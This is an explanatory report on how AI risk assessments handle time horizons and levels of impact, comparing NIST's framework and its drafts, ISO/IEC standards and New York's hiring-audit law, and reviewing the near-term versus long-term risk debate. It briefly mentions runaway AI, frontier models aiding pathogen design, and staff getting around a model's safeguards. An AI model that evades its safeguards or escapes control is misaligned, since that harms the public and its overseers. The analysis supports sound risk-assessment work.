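# Time Horizons and Scales of Impact in AI Risk Assessment

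## What time horizon and scale mean in an AI risk assessment

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgement of what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Companies do these assessments before they release or buy a system, and in some places the law requires them to. Every assessor has to decide, openly or by default, how far ahead to look and whose harm to count. One assessor may check a hospital's triage software for errors that could hurt patients next month, while another may ask how the same software will affect the medical profession over twenty years. Both will call the result a risk assessment, though the two may overlap very little.

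A framework is a method or rule for making assessments, such as a standard, a company policy or a statute. An assessment is one application of a framework to one system at one time. If an assessment omits an estimate of long-term harm that its framework requires, the assessor can add it. But if the framework doesn't require one, most assessments under it will probably omit it, however careful the assessors are.

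### Harm, hazard and risk

The basic vocabulary comes from safety engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies, defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. An icy step, for example, is a hazard that could cause a harm such as a broken hip. The risk depends on how many people use the step, how often they slip, whether there is a handrail, and how badly they fall. The risk from an AI system similarly depends on how many decisions it makes, how often it errs, whether anyone catches the error in time, and how much harm an uncaught error does.

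When applied to AI, the engineers' definition of harm has no obvious place for discrimination or lost privacy. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also counts violations of rights and the disruption of critical infrastructure as harms. Critical infrastructure means services such as power, water, transport and payments whose failure would endanger public safety or the economy. The paper uses "AI hazard" for an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, including near misses. So "hazard" may refer to faulty software in one document and to a near miss caused by that software in another.

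The ISO/IEC definition does not specify how to combine likelihood and severity. Many people multiply them, which gives ten expected injuries for both a 1% chance of injuring 1,000 people and the certainty of injuring ten. But a hospital that can treat ten extra patients may be unable to treat 1,000 at once, which is a good reason to record likelihood and severity separately before multiplying them.

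### Four meanings of "time horizon"

AI risk frameworks tend to be imprecise about time. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes AI risks as "long- or short-term". Perset and Aranda's list of the dimensions of harm, drawn from more than 30 frameworks and laws, includes "timeframe", with the values short, medium and long term. But a "long-term risk" could be a harm that starts late, a harm that lasts, or a harm whose estimate covers a long period. Using four separate terms avoids this ambiguity.

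The *time window* is the period covered by an assessment's estimate of the chance of harm. "A 5% chance of failure" is incomplete until the assessor says whether it applies to the next year or the next ten.

*Latency* is the delay between the use of a system and the appearance of the harm it causes. NIST's 2024 generative AI companion to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* contrasts the immediate distress that a deepfake image can cause with the slow effect of disinformation on trust in public institutions. A harm that takes seven years to appear falls outside a five-year assessment window, however likely it is. So does a harm that takes two years to appear if the use that causes it comes in year four.

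*Duration* is how long a harm lasts, including whether anyone can reverse it. A wrong parking fine and a wrongful deportation may both follow within days of a bad decision, but the deportation may affect the person for the rest of their life, while the fine can be corrected with a letter.

Some frameworks run latency and duration together. The reviewers behind *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quote one developer's formula:

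risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The reviewers object that the developer never explains how it arrives at the score for each part. The scoring sensibly rates permanent harm above passing harm, but it also rates gradual harm below sudden harm, so a permanent harm scores lower if it develops slowly. This is a problem unless somebody is watching and can use the extra time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) separates these factors more cleanly, with speed of spread and the time left to intervene bearing on urgency, and reach, duration and reversibility bearing on the potential consequences.

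The *review interval* is how long an assessment stands before someone must repeat it. *When Not to Automate* (2026), a protocol for organisations deciding whether to hand a job to AI, derives the interval from the time window. The user projects a risk score one, three and five years ahead and schedules a review for the first of those dates on which the decision would change. In the worked example, a role scores 0.62 today, the score rises by 0.05 a year, and the limit is 0.70. The projected score is 0.67 after one year and 0.77 after three, so the organisation may automate the role now and must re-evaluate in year three. At that rate, however, the score passes the limit after 1.6 years, so the review comes 1.4 years late because the user checks only three dates.

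Frameworks have their own review dates, which are a separate matter. NIST planned a formal review of its framework by 2028, but a revision is already under way after a White House instruction of July 2025, according to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023).

### One case: a hiring tool in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 applies to software that employers use to score or sort candidates. According to DCWP (2023), the city department that enforces the law, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The rule, included in AGORA's database of AI laws as *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, sets out the minimum content of an audit. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each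 category of people and an impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected category. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

The law requires a review every year but does not address the other three meanings of time horizon. It sets no time window, because the auditor measures what the tool did on existing or test data and makes no forecast. It does not account for latency, so the audit leaves out effects that take a decade to appear, such as a gradual decline in the number of women in a trade. It also does not require anyone to find out how long rejected applicants stay out of work.

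Repeating the audit every year partly makes up for this. If the tool starts to favour men in its fourth year, the next audit should detect it. Frequent audits can replace a long window when the harm appears quickly in the data the auditor collects, but they don't help with harm that appears elsewhere.

### Levels of impact

Scale of impact is the level at which an assessor counts harm. Five levels are enough for most purposes: individual, group, organisation, society, and the world and its ecosystems. NIST also lists communities separately, whereas Perset and Aranda treat a community as a kind of group. They also separate the type of victim from geographic scale, which runs from a single entity to the whole globe. This separation is worth copying because geographic reach doesn't determine who is harmed. A software fault that stops one bank's work in forty countries is global, though it may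 harm only that organisation. A failed flood warning in a single valley is local but can severely harm a whole community.

Some harms may be visible only at certain scales. A rejected job applicant can rarely tell whether the hiring tool was biased, because a single rejection has many other possible explanations. The bias shows up only when someone compares rejection rates across groups.

Harm to a whole society may come as one large event or as many small ones. Perset and Aranda define an "AI disaster" as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope, and they note that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one. This accumulative harm is easy to overlook because no single case would prompt anyone to investigate. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that seemingly minor risks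 can combine and amplify one another, which an analyst who studies each component alone will not see.

Suppose ten employers each use a different hiring tool, and each tool wrongly rejects one in five qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten employers reject the same qualified person is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same tool, and it always treats the same application the same way, the chance is one in five. An audit of error rates at any one employer would give the same result in both cases. NIST calls this reliance on one model "algorithmic monoculture". Engineers would call the resulting rejections a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier or flaw.

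### Narrow systems, general-purpose models and frontier models

A narrow system performs one task, such as forecasting electricity demand. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Each law sets its own threshold for which models count as frontier models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions and gives chess programs and the ranking of search results as examples of narrow AI.

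Capability and possible harm are different measures, so these categories do not rank systems by danger. Capability is what a system can do, while the harm it could cause also depends on what people connect it to, how many others rely on it, and whether anyone can step in when it fails. A demand forecaster cannot write a sentence, but if a grid operator schedules power stations by its output, an error on a cold evening could leave a region short of electricity. A frontier model is far more capable, yet nearly harmless when used to draft party invitations. NIST gives a more serious example in its generative AI volume: highly specialised biological and chemical design tools may give users design abilities that text-based language models do not, including the ability to design harmful agents.

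Guidance can mislead an assessor here. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) suggests that systems may initially deserve lower priority if they interact only with other computers and were trained on non-sensitive data, such as measurements of the physical environment. Many grid forecasting systems fit that description. NIST adds that such systems can have "downstream safety or social implications", and an assessor of infrastructure should give that caveat more weight than the suggestion of lower priority.

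Lawmakers can sort AI systems by use or by capability, and the European Union's AI Act does both. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) lists hiring, credit and critical infrastructure among the uses that the Act treats as high-risk. The Act reserves the term "systemic risk" for risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, so a narrow system that blacks out a country has not produced a systemic risk in the Act's sense. Bengio and colleagues use the same term for risks that arise when AI changes human behaviour, organisations or the structure of society.

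It is harder to know where to start when assessing a general-purpose model than a demand forecaster, because nobody can list all of a general-purpose model's uses in advance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their models are safe, notes that it is still unclear which hazardous events an assessor of a frontier system should identify.

### A table for checking coverage

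With these terms, a reader can check any framework against a table with scale in the rows and time in the columns. The columns measure latency, so each cell shows whether the framework would catch a harm that appears at that scale after that delay. The time window sets the longest delay an assessment can cover. Duration is part of each harm's severity, and the review interval goes in a note beside the table. The column boundaries at one and five years are a convention, and an assessor may move them to suit the system.

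A framework can cover a cell in three grades:

- *Named*: the framework identifies a particular harm at that level and delay. A general remark that risks may be long-term does not count.
- *Estimated*: it requires the assessor to estimate the likelihood or severity of that harm.
- *Acted on*: it requires someone to redesign, restrict or stop using the system if the harm is likely or severe enough.

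The grades follow the order of steps in the ISO/IEC guide, where the assessor identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risk, and then reduces it until it is tolerable. Here is the table for Local Law 144, with illustrative harms.

| Scale of impact | Within a year of use | After one to five years | After more than five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | A qualified applicant loses a job: not covered | Repeated rejections push down the applicant's pay: not covered | The applicant retires on a smaller pension: not covered |
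| Group | The tool selects women at a lower rate than men: **estimated** | Fewer women reach senior posts: not covered | Women leave the occupation: not covered |
| Organisation | The employer misses good candidates: not covered | The workforce becomes too uniform: not covered | Managers can no longer hire without the tool: not covered |
| Society | Many employers reject the same people: not covered | Some people cannot find work in a whole trade: not covered | Inequality between groups widens: not covered |
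| World and its ecosystems | No plausible harm | No plausible harm | No plausible harm |

The only covered cell reaches only "estimated" because the law does not specify what an employer must do about a poor impact ratio. The ban applies to any tool without a recent audit, regardless of the size of the disparity. NIST goes further, advising that development and deployment stop where severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until people can manage the risk. Its framework is voluntary, however, so anyone who enters "acted on" should also note whether the duty is legally binding.

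An estimate does not have to be precise to count. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, where data are scarce. An estimate may also be wrong. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. The grades record only what a framework requires, so the quality of the resulting numbers needs a separate check.

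The city wrote Local Law 144 to deal with bias in hiring, so its eleven uncovered cells do not make it a bad law. Other rules may cover some of those cells, and an uncovered cell is a gap only when no other framework that applies to the system covers it. NIST warns that an inability to measure a risk does not show it to be high or low, so a missing estimate does not mean that the risk is small. An assessor who looks for a harm and finds none should record that, as in the bottom row, because a later reader cannot otherwise tell whether anyone considered an empty cell.

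## Deciding whether one assessment should cover both immediate and distant harms

One assessor can fill in a whole coverage table, or several can divide it. Someone has to decide early whether a harm that may appear next month belongs in the same assessment as one that may appear in twenty years, or one that would kill millions. The decision affects who does the work, what evidence they accept and who must act on the result. AI researchers have argued for about ten years over which of these harms deserve attention at all.

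### How the two fields separated

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces the split to the early days of AI. Pioneers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to match human thinking soon, and in 1965 Good warned that such machines might then improve themselves far beyond us. When the predictions failed, most researchers turned to narrow systems, and some worried that talk of human-level machines would damage their reputations. In the 2010s, rapid progress in machine learning and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) revived the concern. Critics soon objected, including Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, who wrote in The New York Times in 2016 that the concern distracted from the discrimination that existing systems already cause.

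Baum calls the two camps "futurists" and "presentists". Many futurists start from the principle that all lives count equally, including future ones, and conclude that even a small chance of human extinction matters more than almost any present problem. Presentists prefer to work on systems they can observe and test. Baum points out that the same principle of equality leads some people to fight racial bias and others to neglect it.

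In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the divide between these concerns a mistake, but it has lasted. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and examined who wrote with whom. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety, which mostly concerns controlling advanced systems, or AI ethics, which mostly concerns fairness and accountability. Individual researchers are less divided than this suggests, since 51% of those with at least two papers had published work that matched keywords from both fields.

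The split between presentists and futurists left the medium term neglected. Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) proposes that some intermediate period is close enough to matter to presentists and consequential enough to matter to futurists. It also raises the opposite possibility, a "dead zone" too uncertain for presentists and too unimportant for futurists. One reason for the neglect, according to Parson's *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (2020), is that researchers can observe immediate effects and reason about an imagined superintelligence from its assumed properties, but have few methods for studying anything in between. Many of the harms that matter to an infrastructure operator fall in this intermediate period.

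### Four distinctions inside "near-term" and "long-term"

An organisation might try to settle the matter by giving near-term harms to one team and long-term harms to another. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, show why this can go wrong. They collected definitions of the two terms and found that writers were using them for four different things:

- *Capabilities*: whether the concern is about current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
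- *Impacts*: whether the effects on society are immediate or far in the future.
- *Certainty*: whether people understand the problem well or have to speculate.
- *Extremity*: whether the focus is on effects of every size or on especially large ones.

Each of these is a spectrum, and writers often switch between them. One definition in the collection identifies near-term issues by date, as those society faces today, but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly with much more advanced AI. This confusion can undermine an argument. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's case did not depend on it arriving soon.

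Applying the four dimensions to three possible harms shows what the confusion could do to an assessment. The ratings are illustrative.

| Harm | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool rejects more women than men | Current | Within weeks | High | Moderate |
| Software runs a waterworks for ten years, staff forget how to run it by hand, and the software fails | Current | After ten years | Medium | Severe for one city |
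| A terrorist group uses a frontier model to design a pathogen | Advanced | Perhaps within months of release | Low | Extreme |

The hiring tool is a near-term problem by any definition. The waterworks is near-term by capability but long-term by impact. If the near-term team goes by the date of the harm and the long-term team looks only at advanced AI, each will leave the waterworks to the other. Such cases are common with long-lived equipment. Baum gives the example of an American bomber, built in the 1960s and due to serve through the 2050s, that could still be running today's algorithms in thirty years.

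The pathogen example shows that an extreme harm can be near-term. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on the likelihood of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, a period that an ordinary business plan could cover.

Prunkl and Whittlestone were writing for researchers choosing what to study, so an assessor needs to adapt their list. "Impacts" corresponds to latency, while "extremity" combines severity with scale. "Certainty" describes the evidence for a harm rather than the harm itself, so it belongs beside the estimate of the harm. The list does not include duration separately, so it cannot distinguish a wrongful deportation from a mistaken parking fine that arrives just as quickly.

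### Reasons to keep the assessments separate

Immediate harms usually leave records. An auditor can count the women a hiring tool rejected, but there are no past cases of AI-caused extinction to count, so estimates of extreme risk rest largely on expert judgement, whose reliability a later section discusses. The hiring audit needs a statistician and perhaps an employment lawyer, whereas an assessment of AI-assisted pathogen risk needs a virologist and a security specialist. A city department can enforce a hiring law but has no power over the release of a frontier model.

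The two kinds of harm also call for different standards of proof. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency room doctors treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one does so much harm, whereas criminal courts let some guilty people go to protect the innocent. Price concludes that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. An assessor who applies the court's standard to everything will dismiss most catastrophic risks, while applying the emergency room's standard to everything will mean wrongly judging many hiring tools to be discriminatory. Price still favours looking at both kinds of risk together, and a single assessment can do this if its standard of proof varies with the severity of the harm.

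A more serious difficulty is that extreme risks can outweigh everything else. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, objects to multiplying a small probability by a nearly unlimited number of future lives. The problem remains even if only people alive today are counted. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of human extinction at one in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that comes to 80,000 expected deaths. A benefits system that wrongly cuts off 5,000 families looks trivial by comparison, even though the assessor may have measured the number of families and only guessed the probability of extinction.

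Loi and colleagues add that some wrongs, such as violations of basic rights, should never be traded against benefits elsewhere. Both objections are strong against an assessment that adds all harms into one score, but weaker against one that reports each harm separately and treats legal rights as limits on what anyone may do.

### Reasons to combine them

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, point out that companies routinely deal with very different risks together. In their example, a chemical firm faces spills this year and a later threat to its whole way of doing business. If two executives raise these concerns at the same meeting, a competent board plans for both. Sætra and Danaher suggest placing AI risks on one chart of likelihood against impact. They place discrimination as very likely but less damaging than extinction, and runaway AI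 as unlikely but enormously damaging, though they stress that these placements are tentative. The response to each risk should be proportionate, and an organisation may acknowledge a risk and still tolerate it for now.

One weakness of the analogy is that the chemical firm's board controls one budget and the firm will suffer from either failure, whereas an employer who buys a hiring tool will not suffer most of the harm if inequality widens over twenty years. Sætra and Danaher similarly remark that passing a risk to someone else works for a corporation but not for society. They also accept that some critics would refuse to discuss a shared chart, either because they distrust the people who warn of extinction or because they regard the choice of which risks to chart as political.

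A better reason for combining the work is that immediate and distant harms may have the same cause. Suppose a council dismisses the staff who check its automated benefits decisions. Some claimants wrongly lose money within weeks, and ten years later nobody remembers how to run the service without the software. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems could make other existential risks worse. Kasirzadeh's related accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller AI harms could together produce a catastrophe. Loi and colleagues, though wary of extinction talk, describe a path from rights violations through weakened democracy to a society that cannot cope with existential threats. None of this establishes how likely such paths are, and finding out requires assessing both the immediate and the distant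 harms.

Present choices can also limit later ones. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* gives this as the main reason for people who worry about the distant future to care about current policy. People working on present problems can in turn benefit from the other group's forecasting and contingency plans.

Some remedies reduce both immediate and distant harms. Baum suggests that research on making current systems safer may provide a foundation for safer advanced ones, and that regulators set up now may last for decades. Other remedies help only with immediate harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that removing biased material from training data might do nothing about existential risk. A remedy for one harm can also worsen another. Software that overrides a waterworks operator may prevent mistakes this year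 while eroding the skill the operator will need when the software fails. If separate teams assessed the immediate and distant harms, each could approve the part it reviewed and miss this tradeoff.

### Whether extreme risks distract from present harms

Many critics of a joint approach fear that talk of catastrophe takes attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) presents this diversion of policy attention and funding as fact. Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument in steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not yet exist. The argument concludes that such talk distracts from real harms today. Each step is a causal claim that evidence could support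 or undermine.

The best experimental evidence is about public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated one or more of the following: how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Only the third experiment asked about all three.

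The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group of the third experiment considered more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, however, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which points towards distraction. After correction for the large number of tests, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance.

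The experiments are therefore evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because participants read a handful of headlines once. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks. They could rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a regulator with one vacancy has to choose which specialist to hire. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators remain an open question.

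Evidence about institutions is much thinner. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because that bill did not cover smaller, specialised models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also cite steady or growing public interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction may occur. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risk. Their examples also don't establish what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. The Trump administration has since begun dismantling Biden's policies.

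On the other side, Loi and colleagues report that the funder Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to research on aligning AI with human goals, and that its fellowship programme placed someone in the office of a senator who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence of money and influence, but it would be evidence of distraction only if some of that money or time would otherwise have gone to present harms. The Future of Life Institute (2018) thought this unlikely because it saw funding for the two fields as separate and growing, but that judgement is eight years old and comes from an interested party. In Roytburg and Miller's sample, the fields were almost equal in size, with 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. Ethics research has clearly survived, though it might have grown faster without the competition.

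AI's benefits may compete with immediate harms for officials' attention more than distant catastrophes do. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed all 18 reports that US state AI committees had published and found that the reports emphasised benefits over risks and tended to discuss the risks only briefly.

A convincing test of whether work on extreme risks distracts regulators from immediate harms would track the budgets and staff time of similar regulators, only some of which had taken on extreme risks. Until someone does that, the possibility of distraction is a reason to protect the time spent on immediate harms, but a poor reason to leave distant harms out of the assessment.

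### One assessment, two linked ones, or layers

A single assessment suits a system with a known use, run by an organisation that can act on most of the harms. A water company that buys control software is responsible both for next week's supply and for keeping its staff able to run the plant by hand, so splitting the assessment would mostly create a gap in coverage. The assessor should report immediate and distant harms separately instead of adding them up, and set aside fixed hours for the immediate ones so that anyone checking the timesheets can see if the distant harms start to take over.

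Two linked assessments work better than one when different organisations have the evidence about immediate and distant harms and the power to act on it. Suppose an employer uses a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model. The employer can measure whom the tool rejects, while the model's developer is better placed to test whether the model could help someone design a pathogen. The two need to exchange findings. If the developer changes the model, the employer should repeat the bias audit, and if the employer's staff discover a way around the model's safeguards, the employer should tell the developer. Someone must also take responsibility for harms that neither assessment covers, such as many employers rejecting the same applicant.

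A layered assessment begins with a brief look at every cell of the coverage table and goes deeper only where there is reason to. This suits an organisation with many systems and few assessors, such as a hospital that cannot commission a twenty-year study of each of its sixty AI tools. The assessor can use Price's principle to decide which harms need a closer look. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing ambulance dispatch across a region needs further work, while a one-in-ten chance of some misdirected letters may not. The weakness of this approach is that a harm nobody thinks of during the brief look gets no further attention. An outsider can help by checking the list of harms, and the assessor should repeat the brief look at every review. If the assessor finds a serious harm that the hospital cannot prevent alone, such as one caused by a flaw in software that every hospital in the region uses,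 the assessor should report it to a body that can act on it.

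## Checking what general risk frameworks and impact assessments cover

Several frameworks are meant for any AI system, from a spam filter to a frontier model. They matter most for a system that no special law covers, because they may be the only frameworks its assessor uses. Almost all of them mention harm to society and some mention long-term harm, but few require anyone to look for long-term harm to society, so the assessor generally has to add that step.

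### NIST's framework

The NIST framework of 2023 divides risk management into four functions. Organisations set policies and responsibilities under Govern, identify the system's context and possible impacts under Map, test and track the risks under Measure, and decide what to do about them under Manage. The functions contain 72 subcategories, each a short statement of something an organisation should have done. For example, NIST does not set a limit on risk, but under Map 1.5 the organisation should have decided and written down how much it will tolerate.

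The framework covers every level of impact. Map 1.1 calls for identifying potential effects on "individuals, communities, organizations, society, and the planet", and a chart of example harms ranges from one person's lost economic opportunity to damage to the global financial system. The later steps cover the planet less fully. The heading of Map 5, where the organisation characterises impacts, leaves it out, and Measure 2.12 covers only the environmental impact of "AI model training and management activities". That includes the electricity used to train a dam's control software but not the fish that die when the software releases water at the wrong moment, which count only if the assessor thought of them under Map 1.1.

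Map 5.1 addresses estimation by calling for the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact". This meets the standard for the grade "estimated" at any scale and after any delay, but it has two weaknesses. It covers only impacts that someone has identified, and it doesn't specify a period for the likelihood. For a floodgate with a 1% chance of failing each year, an assessor could satisfy Map 5.1 by reporting either 1%, the chance of failure over the next year, or about 18%, the chance over the next twenty years.

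Map 5.1 also lists the evidence an assessor may use: expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports, outside feedback "or other data". Much of this evidence concerns harms that have already happened. If a harm takes ten years to appear and the technology is three years old, there will be no reports of it yet, and an assessor who relies on incident reports may wrongly conclude that the harm is unlikely. Forecasts and expert judgement could count as "other data", but an assessor can comply without using either.

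NIST recognises that some risks "may be latent at a given point in time" and may grow as a system changes, and it addresses them through monitoring. Measure 3.1 calls for people and procedures to track unanticipated risks, and Measure 3.3 for a way that users and affected communities can report problems and appeal. Govern 1.5 leaves the frequency of reviews to the organisation. A complaints channel works well for a person whose benefits stop without warning, but badly for someone rejected by ten employers who all use the same hiring tool, because that person has no way of knowing what the rejections have in common.

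NIST gives three examples of when to stop developing or using a system, which are when serious impacts are "imminent", when severe harms are "actually occurring", and when there are catastrophic risks. The first two depend on timing, so a severe but non-catastrophic harm that is ten years away matches none of the three. An organisation may still stop for other reasons, since these are only examples, but a manager who wants to carry on could point to this wording.

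A supplier's claim to follow the framework is little evidence that it has assessed distant harms. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the subcategories are not a checklist, and an organisation may select the ones it wants. A buyer who cares about distant harms should ask for the supplier's Map 5.1 record and check which impacts it lists and over what period.

### The generative AI profile

NIST's 2024 profile adapts the framework to generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). It includes "scope" and "time scale" among the ways risks vary, so it comes closer than the main framework to a table of scale against time.

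NIST divides scope into three levels: the model or system, the particular use, and the "ecosystem", which covers anything beyond a single system or organisation. These levels describe where a risk arises, not who suffers the harm. A fault in one hospital's model arises at the system level whether it injures one patient or corrupts the medical records of a whole city. A coverage table that uses these levels as rows would therefore put both cases in the same row.

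On time scale, the profile notes that risks "may materialize abruptly or across extended periods". Its example of disinformation slowly weakening trust in public institutions names a specific societal harm, so the profile is rated "named" in a cell that many frameworks leave empty. It makes little use of time scale when discussing priorities. It suggests that organisations allocate resources by severity and likelihood, "including where and how these risks manifest", but does not mention when they manifest.

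The profile then defines twelve risks, including false output, leaks of personal data and easier access to weapons knowledge. In introducing the list, NIST gives effects on labour markets as an example of an ecosystem risk, but none of the twelve definitions concerns jobs. An organisation could therefore assess all twelve risks without considering how its product affects employment.

According to a footnote in the profile, harm presumes a baseline, which is what would have happened without the AI system. This baseline gets harder to estimate as the time window grows. It is obvious for a deepfake published yesterday, but for employment in 2036 an assessor would have to estimate how many jobs there would have been without AI, and two careful estimates could differ by more than the size of the effect. The assessor can at least record the baseline so that later readers know what the harm was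 measured against.

NIST also limits the profile to risks with existing evidence and leaves out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". This is defensible for a practical guide, but the evidence dates from July 2024 or earlier. For example, the profile cites research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. That finding describes the models of the time, and anyone using the profile now needs newer evidence. The exclusion also suits a five-year assessment poorly, since a company that builds on someone else's model will probably replace that model several times in that period.

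The suggested actions mainly address four topics that NIST's working group chose: governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents. Testing before deployment can catch a model that gives dangerous medical advice, but it is much less likely to catch a loss of skill among doctors who have relied on the model for six years.

### Draft version 2.0

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's second version under a misleading new name, the *Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. gHale (2026) explains in *AI Risk Management Framework Updated*, a report on an industrial security news site, that the US administration is trying to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the draft covers ordinary AI systems. The OCC (2026), a US banking regulator, also uses "super intelligence" in guidance for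 its examiners, where the examples include credit decisions and fraud detection. In the literature on long-term risk, superintelligence means a machine far more capable than any human, so people searching for documents on that subject will now also find documents about ordinary AI.

According to gHale, the draft keeps the four functions and the 72 subcategories. NIST made it backward-compatible, so organisations that follow version 1.0 should not need to change much. The new material covers generative AI and agentic AI, which can carry out a series of actions by itself. The draft also clarifies an organisation's roles, ties the functions more closely to the stages of a system's life, and puts more emphasis on using risk management to gain AI's benefits. The public can comment until 8 February 2027.

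None of these changes is aimed at time windows or distant harms. The wording of individual subcategories still needs checking, because what they cover could change even if there are still 72 of them. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Version 1.0 has a category on workforce diversity, Govern 3, as well as the subcategory on environmental impact. Misinformation and climate change both do much of their damage slowly and to very large numbers of people, and the coverage table shows that frameworks are already weakest on harms of this kind.

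An organisation moving to the new version should compare those passages, along with Map 1.1 and Map 5.1, before assuming its old coverage carries over. Deleting a reference to a harm from a voluntary framework removes a reminder to assess it, though anyone can still do so. Until NIST publishes a final version, assessors should state which version they followed.

### The ISO/IEC standards

The international standard ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) on assessing how an AI system affects people and society. Companies more often advertise a certificate under a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which Irigoyen and colleagues describe as covering policy, roles, objectives and continuous improvement. The certificate shows that a company has a system for managing AI, but not how far ahead the company looked when it assessed a particular product.

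The two guidance standards differ in whose interests they start from. ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO 31000, a general risk management standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's own objectives. If a water company's objectives include a reliable supply for the town, the assessment covers harm to residents. If its only objective is profit, the same harm counts only indirectly, through fines, lawsuits and lost contracts. A harm that costs the company nothing may be left out entirely. ISO/IEC 42005 avoids this problem by starting from the individuals, groups and societies that the system could affect. A company that uses both standards should keep the results separate, because a harm that is trivial for the company can be severe for the town.

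ISO 31000 recommends considering "time-related factors" when analysing risk. This could mean the time window, latency, duration or review interval, so an assessor who considers only one of them can claim to have followed the advice. An assessment template can fix this by including a separate line for each of the four.

### Impact assessments from public bodies

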